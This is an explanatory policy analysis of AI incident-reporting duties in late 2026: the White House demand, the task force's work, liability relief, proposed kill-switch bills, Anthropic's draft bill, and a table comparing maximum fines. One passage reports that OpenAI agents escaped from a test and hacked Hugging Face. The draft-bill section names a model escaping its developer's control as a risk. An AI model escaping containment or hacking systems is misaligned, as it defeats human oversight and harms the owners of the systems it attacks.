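The administration could instead have used section 705 to have BIS survey AI developers about incidents. Questions about agents that break into computer networks would have been easier to tie to defense than questions about mistakes on visa forms, which have little to do with what American industry can supply.

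The other duties also probably would not have covered the visa applications. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Biden's order would have come closer, because its interim list of tests included a model's ability to use software to influence real events. But a company could have argued that it was testing something else, and it would have reported the result only when BIS next asked. The White House therefore had a real gap to fill, though it chose a weak way to fill it.

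### What followed the statement

Four days later, Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Since then officials have mostly worked on voluntary arrangements.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started a 120-day period for its recommendations, ending about 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including biosecurity and the control of models. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took on the job of building a system for companies to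 warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems.

The next day NIST joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. On 17 October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". But MeriTalk (2026) reported that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, eight days after officials had called reporting "not optional".

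The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil AI cases, including fraud by companies, and to write guidance on prosecutions. An internal memo cannot create a crime, so prosecutors could charge a developer that kept an incident secret only under existing criminal law.

The White House task force met again on 12 November, and Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. After the meeting, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had still not announced any mandatory requirements.

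The only recommendation known so far would reduce penalties. In November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents and a shift away from threatening them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses AI attackers overwhelm. Geller's version fits better with CNA's account of the 12 November meeting, where officials discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. If Geller is right, the recommendation would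 not protect an AI developer whose own model caused an attack.

Legal immunity may well produce more reports than a threat with no law behind it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies some legal protection when they share information about digital threats. Congress extended that act only until December 2026, in the same stopgap law that almost certainly extended the DPA. If both lapse, the government will lose an incentive for voluntary reports and much of its power to require reports.

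On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the agreed dates is for incident reporting.

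### Bills that would let the government stop a model

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of both parties responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

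Officials would have lacked this power in the bioweapon case, and the developer's own report would have been strong evidence for using it. But a company that could lose its model over a bad result would have a much stronger reason not to look for one than developers had in 2024. A shutdown law would therefore work better with a duty to run tests, like the one in the EU.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that a large bipartisan majority might support "kill switches" and mandatory incident reporting to Congress, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls.

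Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto such a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all voted to override, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Ending a filibuster would take only four Republican senators. Congress could also attach AI provisions to a bill that Trump can't easily reject, such as the next funding act.

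Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. It would require large developers to test their models and report major safety incidents to Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

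The bioweapon report might not have met that standard. The volunteers' results showed that the model could help someone make a weapon, but a judge could have asked how soon anyone was likely to try. The bill would also bar every other agency from suspending a model, and seems to prevent Commerce from doing so by letter, as Lutnick did in June. It would protect Anthropic from the kind of order that shut down its models, and give the government a clear legal way to suspend models, which it now lacks. The draft would override some state laws on incident reporting. It is early and private, and Congress is considering several rival proposals.

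### The figures for one company

The table shows the most that a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion last year could be fined for a single violation. The figure for the 2023 duty is based on the general federal fine statute.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | For this company | Who can enforce it | Can officials stop the model? | Law made for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
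| 2023 US reporting duty | Ended January 2025 | $200,000 for refusing, $500,000 for lying; no fixed limit for contempt | $200,000 or $500,000 | Justice Department, in court | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | European Commission | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million | $1 million | State attorney general, in court | No | Yes |
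| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general, in court | No | Yes |
| White House demand | Announced October 2026 | None named | None | Not specified | No | No law cited |
| Homeland Security bill | Not law | None yet | None yet | Homeland Security | Yes, if enacted | Yes |

The company earns $20 billion a year, or about $38,000 a minute. It would take a little over five minutes to earn enough to pay the 2023 fine for refusing, 26 minutes for California's maximum fine, and 11 days for the European maximum. California would need to fine it for 600 separate violations to match the European maximum, and New York for about 200.

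The 2023 duty also carried a possible prison term, whereas California, New York and the EU rely on fines for their reporting duties. An individual executive may therefore have had more to fear from it than from the other laws, although the company itself had much less to lose.

The newer laws are also harder to challenge on the ground that the order's critics raised, because the AI Act and SB 53 were clearly meant to cover AI safety. Unlike the DPA, they don't need regular renewal. But Congress could pass a law that overrides the California and New York reporting duties, which is one reason the largest developers might prefer a federal bill.
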